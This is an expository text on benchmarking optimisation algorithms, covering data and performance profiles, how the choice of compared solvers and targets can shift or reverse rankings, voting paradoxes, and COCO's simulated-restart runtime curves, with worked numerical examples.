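C is the better choice for a user with a budget of 30 units, because D solves nothing within that budget. In the performance profile, however, D's curve is above C's throughout. Only one algorithm solves each problem, so that algorithm is automatically the fastest on it, and the curves are flat lines at 40% for C and 60% for D. They would look the same whether D needed 5 units per problem or 90, as long as the experiment ran long enough for D to finish.

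Moré and Wild call this an extreme case, but their own results include a milder one. On the piecewise-smooth problems with τ = 10⁻⁵, APPSPACK solved more problems than NMSMAX at every budget from 25 to 100 units, yet NMSMAX ends up ahead in the performance profile. That profile counts every problem solved within 1,300 evaluations, which on a two-variable problem is 433 units, far beyond the budgets of the users Moré and Wild had in mind.

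### A new algorithm can move the target

An algorithm's data profile can depend on the other algorithms in the comparison. The formula for d(α) contains only the algorithm's own runtimes, but those runtimes depend on the target, and the target depends on fL, the best value that *any* of the algorithms found. Moré and Wild nevertheless state that the profile is independent of the other algorithms, and Beiranvand and colleagues repeat this. So does *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms* (2017), which presents independence as the reason for inventing data profiles.

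If a problem has f(x0) = 100, fL = 0 and τ = 0.1, the target is 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. If a newly added algorithm then finds a point with value −100, the target becomes −100 + 0.1 × 200 = −80. An algorithm that had reached 0, previously the best result, no longer counts as having solved the problem.

If the budget stays the same, adding an algorithm can never raise the existing curves. Lowering fL by some amount lowers the target by 1 − τ times that amount, so every older runtime either stays the same or gets longer. The older algorithms need not suffer equally, however, and their order can change. Suppose that one algorithm is quick, reaching 10 after 50 evaluations and then stalling at 5. Another is slow but thorough. It needs 200 evaluations to reach 10 and 400 to reach 1, and it ends at 0. A third algorithm then joins and finds −10:

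| Algorithms compared | fL | Target | Runtime of the quick algorithm | Runtime of the thorough algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Three | −10 | 1 | unsuccessful | 400 |

The quick algorithm is four times faster in the first comparison and fails in the second, although neither run has changed.

A new solver is more likely to put the target out of reach of every older run when the tolerance τ is strict. Suppose the problem is rescaled so that f(x0) = 1 and the old fL is 0, and the new solver reaches −δ. The new target is then −δ + τ(1 + δ). No older run reaches it if it is below zero, which happens when δ exceeds τ/(1 − τ). For τ = 0.1, the new solver has to extend the best previous reduction by more than 11%. For τ = 10⁻⁵, about 0.001% is enough.

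A larger budget can have the same effect as adding a new algorithm, because longer runs may find a lower fL. If the target were fixed, longer runs would only extend the curves to the right, but a lower fL can also lower the part already drawn. In Moré and Wild's experiment, the height of a curve at 10 units depends on the best value that any algorithm reached in 1,300 evaluations.

Fasano, Piermarini and Roma (2026) come close to making this point in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*. They too write that leaving an algorithm out of a data profile doesn't affect the other curves. But they also propose a curve that shows the fraction of problems solved at each τ, and they prove that it depends on the other algorithms whenever those algorithms determine fL. Their curve uses the same inequality as a data profile, so the same reasoning applies to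 data profiles.

Taking fL from the runs of the algorithms being compared remains common. *Quadratic Envelope Search for Evaluation-Efficient Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) does this for five algorithms on 125 problems, with tolerances of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Huang and colleagues also do it in their benchmarking software. Readers therefore shouldn't compare an algorithm's curves across papers, even if the papers use the same problems and the same τ. Hansen and colleagues prefer ECDFs of runtimes to performance profiles partly because ECDFs can be compared across publications, but this requires the publications to use the same targets.

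One solution is to publish the value of fL for every problem so that later studies can reuse it. Another is to set the targets beforehand. Pauwels, in *Source code for gemseo_benchmark.data_profiles.data_profile*, requires each problem to have a list of targets, from a first acceptable value to the best known one. The targets may be too hard for any algorithm to reach within the budget, which is the risk that worried Moré and Wild, but including some easy targets reduces it. A new algorithm may also go well below the best known value, and the curve would not show the extra progress.

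### When n + 1 is the wrong unit

Moré and Wild describe their scaling as an illustration and expect others to use data profiles more generally. They mention researchers who expected the number of evaluations in randomised global search to grow faster than in proportion to n. *Worst case complexity bounds for linesearch-type derivative-free algorithms* (2023) gives an upper bound of order n² on the number of evaluations that direct search methods, the family to which APPSPACK belongs, need to make the gradient small. If a runtime grew that fast, going from 9 to 49 variables would multiply it by about 30. Dividing by n + 1 would reduce this to a factor of about 6, so large problems would still look harder. Typical runs may be much shorter than the upper bound, though.

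The growth rate also differs between algorithms. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry and Scheinberg, 2025) derives limits of order n² or n for the same basic method, depending on how far apart the method places its points when estimating a gradient. The paper also analyses methods that search only q randomly chosen directions at a time and need q + 1 evaluations for each gradient estimate. With 99 variables and q = 4, one unit of 100 evaluations is enough for 20 such estimates.

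Dividing by n + 1 never changes which algorithm is faster on a given problem, since both runtimes are divided by the same number. It can still change which curve is higher, because it changes the order in which problems enter the plot. Suppose that algorithms E and F solve one problem with 3 variables and one with 19:

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, evaluations | 120 | 160 |
| 19 variables, evaluations | 300 | 200 |
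| 3 variables, units | 30 | 40 |
| 19 variables, units | 15 | 10 |

When budgets are counted in evaluations, E is ahead at small budgets (from 120 up to 160) and F at larger ones (from 200 up to 300). Counting in units reverses the order, with F ahead from 10 up to 15 and E from 30 up to 40. Hansen and colleagues avoid this reversal by never combining problems with different numbers of variables in one curve. Users know how many variables they have before they choose an algorithm, so a separate plot for each number is more useful to them, if the benchmark has enough problems of each size.

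The unit also has to match what the algorithms compute. *A derivative-free trust-region approach for Low Order-Value Optimization problems* (2025) deals with functions whose value is the smallest of r component functions. Its algorithm, LOWDER, can evaluate one component at a time, while the two competitors evaluate the whole function. The paper therefore divides LOWDER's count by r(n + 1) and the competitors' counts by n + 1. With r = 10 and n = 9, 1,000 component evaluations by LOWDER count as 10 units, the same as 100 evaluations of the whole function by a competitor. Beiranvand and colleagues note that any other measure of computational effort could replace t, and any other adjustment for the number of variables could replace n + 1.

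Counting evaluations measures work, not elapsed time. Shi and colleagues point out that an algorithm can easily run the evaluations for a finite-difference gradient in parallel. With enough processors, a whole unit of budget may then take no longer than a single evaluation, but an algorithm that needs each result before it can choose its next point gains nothing from the extra processors.

A data profile of this kind also ignores any evaluations an algorithm makes after it first finds a point that passes the test. A user running a single algorithm doesn't know fL and can't tell when that happens. Huang and colleagues therefore offer a second count, which includes every evaluation until the algorithm stops by itself and treats the problem as solved only if the point it returns passes the test. The original count is right for users who always use their whole budget and keep the best point found.

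## How does a performance profile compare algorithms, and can it rank them?

The horizontal axis of a data profile shows the computational effort each algorithm used. In a performance profile, the older of the two plots, it shows the ratio of that effort to the effort of the fastest algorithm on the same problem. Beiranvand and colleagues call the performance profile a gold standard for comparing optimisation algorithms, and Gould and Scott (2016) counted more than 1,750 citations of Dolan and Moré's paper in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*. The plot is good at showing how often each algorithm comes close to the best one, but it is less reliable as a ranking because each curve depends on which other algorithms are included.

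### Runtime relative to the fastest algorithm

If t is an algorithm's runtime on a problem, its *performance ratio* on that problem is

r = t / (shortest runtime of any compared algorithm on the problem).

The fastest algorithm has a ratio of 1, and an algorithm that takes three times as long has a ratio of 3. The *performance profile* is the ECDF of these ratios,

ρ(τ) = (number of problems with r ≤ τ) / (number of problems).

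Here τ is a ratio of at least 1 and has nothing to do with the tolerance τ of a data profile.

The two algorithms in the ten-problem example have these ratios:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| B | 8 | 7.1 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

A's profile starts at 90% and B's at 10%. At τ = 4, A is still at 90% and B has reached 60%. A's curve is never below B's, although their runtime ECDFs cross and B has the lower mean. The difference comes from problem 10, where A needs 818 thousand more evaluations than B. A's ratio there is 7.8, about the same as B's ratio on problem 1, where B needs only 70 thousand more than A. A performance profile gives an eightfold delay the same weight on an easy problem as on a hard one. It therefore suits a reader who wants to know which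 algorithm is usually faster, but not one who wants to minimize the total number of evaluations over all ten runs.

The left end of the curve, ρ(1), is the share of problems on which the algorithm was fastest. Tied algorithms all count as fastest, so these shares can add up to more than 100% across algorithms. At the right end, the curve levels off at the share of problems the algorithm solved, because Dolan and Moré give every failed run a ratio larger than that of any successful run, while Gould and Scott set it to infinity. Between the two ends, 1 − ρ(τ) is the share of problems on which the algorithm failed or took more than τ times as long as the fastest.

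Dolan and Moré took the idea of the ratio from an earlier comparison by Billups, Dirkse and Ferris, who reported how often each algorithm's time was "competitive" or "very competitive". The limits for these labels were arbitrary. A performance profile plots the share of problems for every τ, so readers can choose their own limit.

### How far a few results can move the curve

As with a runtime ECDF, new results on one of n problems move each curve by at most 1/n at any τ, because the ratios on the other problems stay the same. With 20 problems, the minimum that Beiranvand and colleagues recommend, this limit is 5 percentage points. The gap between two curves can change by twice as much, because the new results may raise one curve and lower the other.

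Dolan and Moré also prove that if an algorithm's ratios change on many problems at once, but none by more than ε, the area between its old and new curves is at most ε. When the old and new ratios are each sorted, values in the same position differ by at most ε, so each of the n steps in the curve moves sideways by at most ε. Each step is 1/n high, so it sweeps out an area of at most ε/n, and all n steps together sweep out at most ε.

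The theorem limits changes in the area but not in the height at a particular τ. If half of an algorithm's ratios are exactly 2 and they rise to 2.01, the curve drops by 50 percentage points at τ = 2, but the area changes by only 0.005. A reader who compares two curves at a single ratio should therefore check that their order is the same at slightly smaller and larger ratios.

Small timing errors can also produce large changes in ratios. Dolan and Moré checked that they could reproduce their times to within 10%. If an algorithm's time rises by 10% and the fastest algorithm's time falls by 10%, the ratio grows by about 22% (1.1/0.9). This raises a ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 and a ratio of 100 to 122, so ε would have to be at least 22. On a logarithmic axis, both steps move by the same distance, and the argument about areas still holds.

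### Four solvers on control and estimation problems

Dolan and Moré tried the plot on four constrained optimisation solvers: LANCELOT, MINOS, SNOPT and LOQO. The benchmark was the set of 44 control and parameter estimation problems whose quartiles appeared earlier. They stopped any run that reached one hour and counted it as unsuccessful. They raised some limits on iterations and problem size but otherwise used the solvers' default settings.

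Which solver looks best depends on where one reads the plot:

| What the user wants | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The fastest solver most often | LOQO, fastest on about 61% of problems |
| At most 4 times the fastest solver's time | LOQO or MINOS, about 70% of problems each |
| 75% of problems solved at the smallest ratio | MINOS, at a ratio of 4.3 |
| Over 90% of problems solved | SNOPT, at ratios above 40 |

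LOQO's curve starts high and then rises slowly. It gains only about 9 percentage points between ratios of 1 and 4, and doesn't reach 75% until a ratio of 13.9. When LOQO isn't the fastest, it is often much slower than the solver that is. SNOPT is the fastest less often than LOQO or MINOS but becomes competitive at a ratio of about 7. The three curves are close together between ratios of 15 and 40.

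The largest ratio of any successful run was 1,043. Dolan and Moré first drew the curves up to a ratio of 10 and then up to 100, but even the second plot left out some results for LANCELOT and LOQO. They finally used a base-2 logarithmic axis, on which each unit is a doubling of the ratio. This fits the whole comparison into one plot, though they admit it is less intuitive to read.

The left end of these curves is less reliable than the rest because the solvers used different stopping rules. Dolan and Moré estimate that this could change computing times by up to a factor of two, which is enough to turn a narrow win into a loss but not to explain a ratio of 13.9.

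On the full benchmark, which adds six more applications, LOQO has the highest curve at every ratio. It is fastest on about 58% of the problems and solves about 87%. Dolan and Moré warn that this doesn't make LOQO faster on every problem. They attribute its larger lead partly to the added problems, which leave the solver more freedom to vary the solution. MINOS and SNOPT were designed for problems with little freedom. They also use only first derivatives, while LOQO uses second derivatives as well.

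### Removing the leader can reverse the order below it

Dolan and Moré recommend performance profiles above all for comparing several solvers. Gould and Scott show that this is where they need the most care. They invent three solvers, unrelated to the A and B above, with these runtimes on five problems:

| Runtime on problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
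| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The ratios of B and C depend on whether A takes part:

| Problem | B, with A | C, with A | B, without A | C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| **Share with a ratio of at most 2** | **40%** | **60%** | **100%** | **60%** |

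With all three solvers in the plot, C leads B by 60% to 40% at a ratio of 2. Removing A leaves the runtimes of B and C unchanged, but B then leads C by 100% to 60%, and B's curve is never below C's.

Most of the reversal comes from problems 4 and 5. B is four times faster than C on both, but A is so fast that B and C both have ratios above 2, so neither problem counts toward either solver's profile at 2. Without A, B is the fastest solver on both problems and C is four times slower, so both problems count for B but not for C.

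Removing a solver can only raise the remaining curves, because the shortest runtime on each problem either stays the same or gets longer, but it may raise some curves more than others. The height at which each curve levels off does not change, because it is the share of problems that the solver solved. A reader can therefore rank all the solvers by this share, provided that the target doesn't depend on which solvers are compared.

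Gould and Scott found the same effect in real data. They timed three solvers, ma97, mi35 and diag, on 207 least-squares problems, which involve minimising a sum of squared errors. Ma97 was the fastest on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%, though ma97 failed on 22 problems and the other two on only 5 each. Mi35 had the fewest wins, and its curve was below the other two at every ratio from 1 to 5, so it looked like the worst of the three. But when Gould and Scott removed ma97 and redrew the plot, mi35's curve was above diag's at every ratio from 1 to 10. Since mi35 rarely won the three-way comparison, most of its wins over diag must have come on problems where ma97 was faster still.

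A group of similar problems in the benchmark could cause such a switch, and they suggest checking for one, but in their experience switches also happen without it.

Dolan and Moré's results need the same caution. MINOS reached 75% of the problems at a lower ratio than SNOPT, but LOQO was the fastest solver on most problems, so both solvers' ratios were mostly measured against LOQO's times. The plot doesn't show that MINOS would beat SNOPT if only those two were compared.

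### Cycles and split votes

Comparing solvers only in pairs would remove the influence of other solvers, but the pairwise results may not form a ranking. *Paradoxes in Numerical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms* (Liu, Gehrlein and colleagues, 2019) treats a benchmark as an election, with problems as voters and algorithms as candidates. An algorithm wins a comparison if it does better than its competitors on the largest number of problems. The size of each win doesn't count, so this rule corresponds only to the left end of a performance profile, ρ(1).

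The first paradox, which they call *cycle ranking*, is the one Condorcet described for elections in 1785. Three problems are enough to produce it:

| Runtime | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| K | 3 | 1 | 2 |

G is faster than H on two of the three problems, H is faster than K on two, and K is faster than G on two, so no algorithm wins both of its pairwise comparisons. In a performance profile of all three, their curves are identical because each has the ratios 1, 2 and 3.

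In the second paradox, *survival of the nonfittest*, the algorithm with the most wins overall loses a pairwise comparison. An example from Liu and colleagues, with the algorithms renamed, has 50 problems:

| Number of problems | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | G | H | K |
| 20 | H | G | K |
| 20 | K | G | H |

Of 50 problems, H and K each win 20 and G wins 10, so G's performance profile starts lowest. But G comes second on the 40 problems it doesn't win, so it beats H on 30 problems and K on 30. The rest of the profile may reflect this. For example, if G were never more than 10% slower than the winner, its curve would reach 100% by a ratio of 1.1.

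Liu and colleagues found both paradoxes in tests of three MATLAB optimisers (particle swarm, a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing). In one set of results, each optimiser beat one of the others by three problems to two and lost to the other by the same score. In another, annealing won the most problems when all three were compared together, with four wins to the swarm's three and the genetic algorithm's two. But in pairwise comparisons, the swarm beat annealing by five to four and the genetic algorithm by seven to two. Liu and colleagues selected 12 problems from a larger collection to illustrate the paradoxes, so these results show that the paradoxes can happen but not how often they do.

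If every ordering of the algorithms were equally likely on each problem, a cycle would occur in about 8.8% of benchmarks with three algorithms and a very large number of problems, and the second paradox in about 22%. In the remaining 69%, the overall winner would also win the pairwise comparisons. This share would fall to 43% with five algorithms and 28% with seven.

Liu and colleagues offer these figures only as a point of reference. The assumption makes all the algorithms equally good on average, so every pairwise comparison is close to a tie and could easily go either way. A benchmark with one clearly superior algorithm should produce fewer paradoxes. If an algorithm is first on more than half of the problems, no competitor can beat it on a majority, so neither paradox can affect first place, though this doesn't determine which algorithm comes second. LOQO was first on more than half of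 the problems in both of Dolan and Moré's tests, as was ma97 in Gould and Scott's.

Cycles can also appear when the votes come from different measures of quality. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for them among language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using six measures that include accuracy, running time and the number of output tokens. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. A subject counts if any three of the measures produce a cycle among any three models, so the result doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

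Mersmann, Preuss and colleagues (2015) note in *Analyzing the BBOB Results by Means of Benchmarking Concepts* that no method of merging results into a ranking can satisfy a complete set of reasonable requirements. Whoever ranks the algorithms has to choose which requirement to give up, and that choice affects the ranking.

### Redrawing the plot without the leader

Gould and Scott's remedy is to find the best solver over the range of ratios that matters, remove it, redraw the plot for the rest, and repeat until two are left. In their invented example, this gives the order A, B, C. In a larger version of their least-squares comparison, the procedure ranked mi35 second, behind ma97, and ranked another solver, rif, higher than it had appeared in the first plot.

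The procedure relies on removing the right solver each time. In the example with 50 problems, H and K are tied for the most wins. If the experimenter removes H first, G then beats K by 30 to 20, and the final order is H, G, K, even though G also beats H by 30 to 20.

In *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018) consider a long series of plots impractical when there are many solvers, for instance when each parameter setting counts as a separate solver. They calculate the same series but average the curves into one plot. In Gould and Scott's example, B's curve at a ratio of 2 is at 40% with A and 100% without, an average of 70%. C's curve is at 60% both times, so B now ranks above C.

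They state that removing the best solver doesn't affect the ranking in a nested profile, but this isn't true in general. Suppose that A wins three of five problems, with B second on each, and C wins the other two. The share of wins is then:

| | With A | Without A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The nested profile puts C above B at a ratio of 1, but without A, B would be above C, by 60% to 40%. Averaging reduces A's influence but doesn't remove it. It also makes a curve's height harder to interpret, because 70% is no longer the share of problems solved within twice any particular solver's time.

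### Comparing two algorithms at a time

Huang and colleagues advise researchers to draw a performance profile for each pair of algorithms as well as the overall plot. This adds three plots for three algorithms and 45 for ten. Liu and colleagues also recommend starting with pairs, because this reveals any cycle, whereas a plot of all the algorithms doesn't show whether its winner would lose a pairwise comparison. If there is a cycle, they suggest using the overall comparison instead.

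For two algorithms, a *log-ratio profile* shows the same information with one bar per problem. The height of each bar is

log₂(runtime of the first algorithm / runtime of the second),

and the plot arranges the bars from lowest to highest. A bar at −1 means that the first algorithm took half as long as the second, and a bar at 1 means that it took twice as long. For A and B in the ten-problem example, the heights are

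−3.0, −2.8, −2.6, −2.2, −2.0, −1.7, −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, 3.0.

A reader sees at once that A wins nine problems by varying factors and loses one by a factor of almost eight.

Huang and colleagues prove that this plot and the performance profile of two algorithms are equivalent, as long as the reader knows how many problems neither algorithm solved. A's profile at τ = 4 comes from counting the bars at or below log₂ 4 = 2, which gives nine out of ten. B's comes from counting the bars at or above −2, which gives six out of ten. If only one algorithm solves a problem, the log-ratio is infinite, and their software cuts the bar off slightly beyond the longest finite one. If neither solves it, the software draws a pale bar at each end of the plot, so the problem counts against both.

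A pairwise plot can depend on a third algorithm if the target comes from the best value found in the whole experiment, as it does in Huang and colleagues' software. If a researcher runs three algorithms but plots only two, the third may have set a target that one of the plotted algorithms could not reach. To prevent this, the researcher has to recompute the target for each pair or fix it beforehand.

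### Curves that do not depend on competitors

The remaining option is to compare runtime ECDFs that use fixed targets, as COCO does. *Paradox-free analysis for comparing the performance of optimization algorithms* (Li, 2022) reports a proof that both paradoxes disappear if the test that decides which results count does not depend on the algorithms being compared.

At a given budget, algorithms can be ranked by how many problems they solve. Suppose algorithm G solves 30 problems within the budget and algorithm H solves 25, including 20 that G also solves. That leaves 10 problems that only G solves and 5 that only H solves. The shared problems cancel out, so G wins the pairwise comparison exactly when it solves more problems in total. Because each comparison depends only on totals, the results can't form a cycle, and the algorithm with the highest total wins whether it is compared with each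 competitor separately or with all of them together. Adding or removing an algorithm doesn't change the others' totals.

A performance profile fails this condition because the fastest competitor's runtime determines which runtimes are within a ratio of 2. A data profile also fails it if its target is based on the best value the compared algorithms found. Fasano and colleagues similarly conclude that an independent reference value removes the cause of the paradoxes in their own curves of solution quality, but that their default, the best value found by the compared solvers, does not.

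Liu and colleagues list COCO among the comparisons in which survival of the nonfittest may occur. That is a risk if someone picks the winner by counting first places, but not if they compare the heights of COCO's curves at one budget, provided that the targets don't come from the algorithms in the plot.

A fixed target still doesn't guarantee a single ranking, because runtime ECDFs can cross. They also lose the problem-by-problem comparison that performance ratios are based on. For example, suppose G takes 1 second on the first problem and 100 on the second, while H takes 2 and 200. H takes twice as long as G on both. If H's two times were swapped, its ECDF would be the same, but it would be 200 times slower than G on the first problem and 50 times faster on the second.

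## How does COCO combine random runs, failures and many targets in one curve?

COCO tests black-box optimisers, which can evaluate a function at any point but have no other information about it. By 2016, dozens of researchers had used the platform to test well over a hundred algorithms, so a new algorithm can be compared with many earlier results.

COCO's main benchmark has 24 functions, each available with different numbers of variables, n. Each function also has many *instances*, versions that differ in, for example, the location of the minimum or the rotation of the variables. These changes prevent an algorithm from doing well merely because it tends to search near zero, where many textbook functions have their minimum.

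In COCO's performance assessment, a problem is a combination of a function, a number of variables, an instance and a target. With the usual 15 instances and 51 targets, the 24 functions give 24 × 15 × 51 = 18,360 problems for each number of variables. These need only 360 runs, because a single run provides a runtime for every target it reaches. Runtimes from the same run aren't independent, so the 18,360 results contain much less information than 18,360 separate runs would.

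### Simulated restarts

Suppose that an algorithm makes ten runs on one function with one target. Four succeed, after 200, 300, 400 and 500 evaluations, and six give up after 1,000. A plain ECDF would level off at 40%. In practice, though, a user whose run fails can start again from a different point. COCO estimates the total cost of doing so from the runs it already has:

1. Pick one of the ten runs at random.
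2. If it failed, write down its 1,000 evaluations and pick again from all ten.
3. When a successful run comes up, add its runtime to the evaluations already written down. The sum is one simulated runtime.
4. Repeat this a hundred to a thousand times and plot the ECDF of the sums.

If the first two picks are failures and the third is the run that took 300 evaluations, the simulated runtime is 2,300.

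The first pick succeeds 40% of the time, so the new curve matches the plain one up to a budget of 1,000. It rises again from 1,200, the lowest possible total for one failed run followed by a successful one. By 1,500 it includes every simulation with at most one failure, or 1 − 0.6² = 64% of all simulations.

| Budget | Plain ECDF | With simulated restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,500 | 40% | 64% |
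| 2,500 | 40% | 78% |
| 5,500 | 40% | 95% |

If none of the ten runs had succeeded, the procedure would never stop. In that case, COCO leaves the runtime undefined and counts the problem only in the denominator.

Because COCO simulates restarts, the final height of its curve is the share of function and target pairs for which *at least one* run succeeded, whereas in a plain ECDF it is the share of runs that succeeded. A cross on each curve marks the median length of the unsuccessful runs. Beyond the cross, the curve depends heavily on simulated restarts and is less trustworthy.

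### The average runtime

The expected cost of restarting until success has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a run succeeds, S the mean runtime of successful runs and U the mean length of failed ones. A user's first run succeeds with probability p and costs S on average. Otherwise the user has spent U and is back at the beginning, with the same expected cost E still ahead:

E = pS + (1 − p)(U + E).

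Solving for E gives

E = S + U(1 − p)/p.

In the example, S is 350, U is 1,000 and p is 0.4, so E = 350 + 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,850. With p estimated from the recorded runs, the formula simplifies to what COCO calls the *average runtime*:

average runtime = (evaluations in all runs, successful or not) / (number of successful runs).

This gives (1,400 + 6,000)/4 = 1,850 again.

The average runtime has a built-in penalty for failure. Each failed run uses 1,000 evaluations, and starting over takes another 1,850 on average. If each failure counts as 2,850, the ordinary mean of the ten results is also 1,850. The algorithm's success rate and the length of its runs determine this penalty, whereas the experimenter has to choose the penalty for the penalised averages discussed earlier.

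Hansen and colleagues trace the measure to a 1997 paper by Price. Hoos and Stützle used the same estimate in 1998 for runs with a common cutoff. They also used runtime ECDFs for single problems before COCO existed, and called such a curve a *run-length distribution* when it counted an algorithm's steps instead of seconds.

One of their examples shows why knowing the mean runtime isn't enough. Suppose an algorithm's runtimes have a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and a user wants a 99% chance of a solution. If the user knows only the mean, they have to allow 10,000 seconds to guarantee that chance. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds. But if the runtimes follow an exponential distribution, as Hoos and Stützle found for several search algorithms, 460 seconds is enough.

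### When simulated restarts mislead

COCO runs the algorithm once on each of 15 instances and treats the runs as 15 repetitions on the same problem. A simulated restart therefore usually continues on a different instance from the one where the run failed. This is reasonable if all the instances are about equally hard. But suppose that, in the example, the algorithm always solves four of the ten instances and never solves the other six. The average runtime would still be 1,850, although no number of restarts would help a user with one of those six. Hansen and colleagues still consider the measure reasonable when instances differ, but harder to interpret.

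Hoos and Stützle had already shown how pooling unlike instances can mislead. They ran the search algorithm WSAT on 100 randomly generated logic problems. On a single problem, the runtimes were roughly exponential, so a run that had already lasted a long time was no less likely to succeed in the next hundred steps than a new one, and restarting gained nothing. Yet when they averaged the 100 distributions, restarting after about 750 steps appeared best. A run that has lasted 750 steps is probably on a hard problem, and the average treats a restart as a new run on a random problem, whereas a user who restarts still has the same hard problem to solve.

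The average runtime also depends on when failed runs stop. With the same successful runs, it would fall to 1,250 if the six failed runs had stopped after 600 evaluations instead of 1,000, and rise to 7,850 if they had continued to 5,000. Hansen and colleagues note that this is a drawback for anyone who regards stopping rules as a minor software detail, but an advantage for anyone who considers them part of the algorithm.

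In *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES*, Tanabe (2026) studied CMA-ES, a leading black-box optimiser whose standard Python library has 15 stopping rules. A run normally ends as soon as any active rule applies, but Tanabe let the runs continue to see whether they would still improve. Two rules triggered by very small changes in function value often took effect before progress had completely ended. One of them was still among the most accurate rules in most cases, so stopping slightly early isn't necessarily a serious fault, and it may save evaluations for the next restart.

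The simulated runtime can be too high when the experimenter imposes a cutoff that stops runs still making progress. Suppose the six failed runs were stopped at 1,000 evaluations but would all have succeeded by 1,200. Without the cutoff, the mean runtime would have been at most 860. The simulation discards the progress of those runs and gives 1,850. Hansen and colleagues warn that the curve is likely to be too pessimistic at and beyond an imposed cutoff if fewer than half of the runs succeed.

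Small numbers of successes are also unreliable. Four successes in 15 runs don't differ significantly from none in 15 at the 5% level. If two equally good algorithms had 15 runs each and four successes between them, one algorithm would have all four about 10% of the time. But in the plot, the algorithm with four successes gets a finite runtime in every simulation and the other gets none.

A single lucky run can affect many targets at once. Suppose all 15 runs on one function get stuck at an error of 1, which leaves 40 of the 51 targets unsolved. If one run had reached an error of 10⁻⁸, all 40 targets would eventually count as solved. The right end of the combined curve for all 24 functions would then rise by 40/1,224, or about 3 percentage points.

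### From one target to fifty-one

The benchmark's designers know the minimum of every function, so COCO can define each target as that minimum plus a fixed error. The 51 default errors run from 10² to 10⁻⁸, each about 1.6 times smaller than the one before. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025), on choosing which algorithm to try after each failed run, uses the same 51 targets. It treats all instances of a function as repetitions, so 24 functions with 51 targets each give 1,224 problems for each number of variables.

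For a single run on a single function, the ECDF over these targets is an upside-down convergence plot. When the error falls to 1, the run has reached 11 of the 51 targets, so the curve is at 22%. When the error falls to 10⁻⁴, the curve is at 61%. Each further tenfold reduction in error adds five targets, or about 10 percentage points, however much computation it takes.

Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with random search, which chooses every point at random. On a simple bowl-shaped function of five variables, it solves almost 20% of the problems within 5,000 evaluations. Reaching 20% takes only ten of the 51 targets, however, and the tenth only requires reducing the error to about 1.6.

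COCO then pools results across functions, but still not across different numbers of variables. It combines problems only if a user can't easily tell them apart before choosing an algorithm and is about equally likely to face any of them. Users often don't know what their function looks like, but sometimes they know a little, for instance that they can optimise each variable separately. COCO therefore also draws curves for five groups of similar functions, and a user with such knowledge should look at the relevant group first.

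### The "best 2009" curve

COCO's plot for all 24 functions has one curve per algorithm and often an extra one labelled "best 2009", which combines results from different algorithms. For each function, target and number of variables, COCO uses the results of the algorithm with the lowest average runtime among those tested at a 2009 workshop. The chosen algorithm can change from one target to the next, even on the same function.

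This composite can perform far better than every algorithm it draws on. Suppose algorithm P needs 10 evaluations on one function and 1,000 on another, while Q needs 1,000 on the first and 10 on the second. Both curves reach 50% at 10 evaluations and 100% at 1,000. The composite takes P's result on the first function and Q's on the second, so it reaches 100% at 10 evaluations.

In the 2009 results, the composite is about two to three times faster than the best single algorithm at each height of the plot, and it solves every problem within about 10⁷ × n evaluations. A user could gain roughly this much speed by knowing which algorithm suits each problem and target, but nobody knows that in advance.

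A real algorithm's curve can still rise above the composite's at some budgets, because COCO selects algorithms for the composite by average runtime. Suppose one algorithm takes 100 evaluations in 14 runs and 100,000 in the fifteenth, while another always takes 1,000. The averages are 6,760 and 1,000, so the composite uses the second algorithm. At a budget of 100, however, the first algorithm has solved the problem in 93% of its runs, while the composite has solved it in none.

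### The range of targets can reverse the order

A curve's position depends on which targets the experimenter includes. Suppose that, at some budget, algorithm V has reached an error of 10⁻⁸ on half of the functions and is stuck at 10 on the rest, while algorithm W has reached 10⁻² on every function.

| Targets | Reached by V | Reached by W |
|---|---|---|
| 51 targets from 10² to 10⁻⁸ | 56% | 41% |
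| 21 targets from 10² to 10⁻² | 64% | 100% |

V leads with COCO's default targets because 30 of the 51 require an error below 10⁻². W leads if the targets stop at 10⁻², a limit that would suit an engineer who doesn't need more precision. A height of about 50% on the pooled curve can therefore mean complete success on half of the functions or moderate success on all of them. Separate curves for each function show which is the case.

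The *number* of targets within a given range is a separate choice, and López-Ibáñez and colleagues examined it in detail. They use the function α(t, z) introduced earlier, the fraction of runs that reach a value of z or lower within t evaluations, which they call the *empirical attainment function*. For m targets and no simulated restarts, the height of the ECDF at budget t is the average of α over the targets:

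F(t) = (α(t, z₁) + α(t, z₂) + … + α(t, zₘ)) / m.

As the experimenter adds more evenly spaced targets, this average approaches the integral of α over the whole range, divided by the length of the range. The integral counts every improvement, including those between two targets, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose individual targets.

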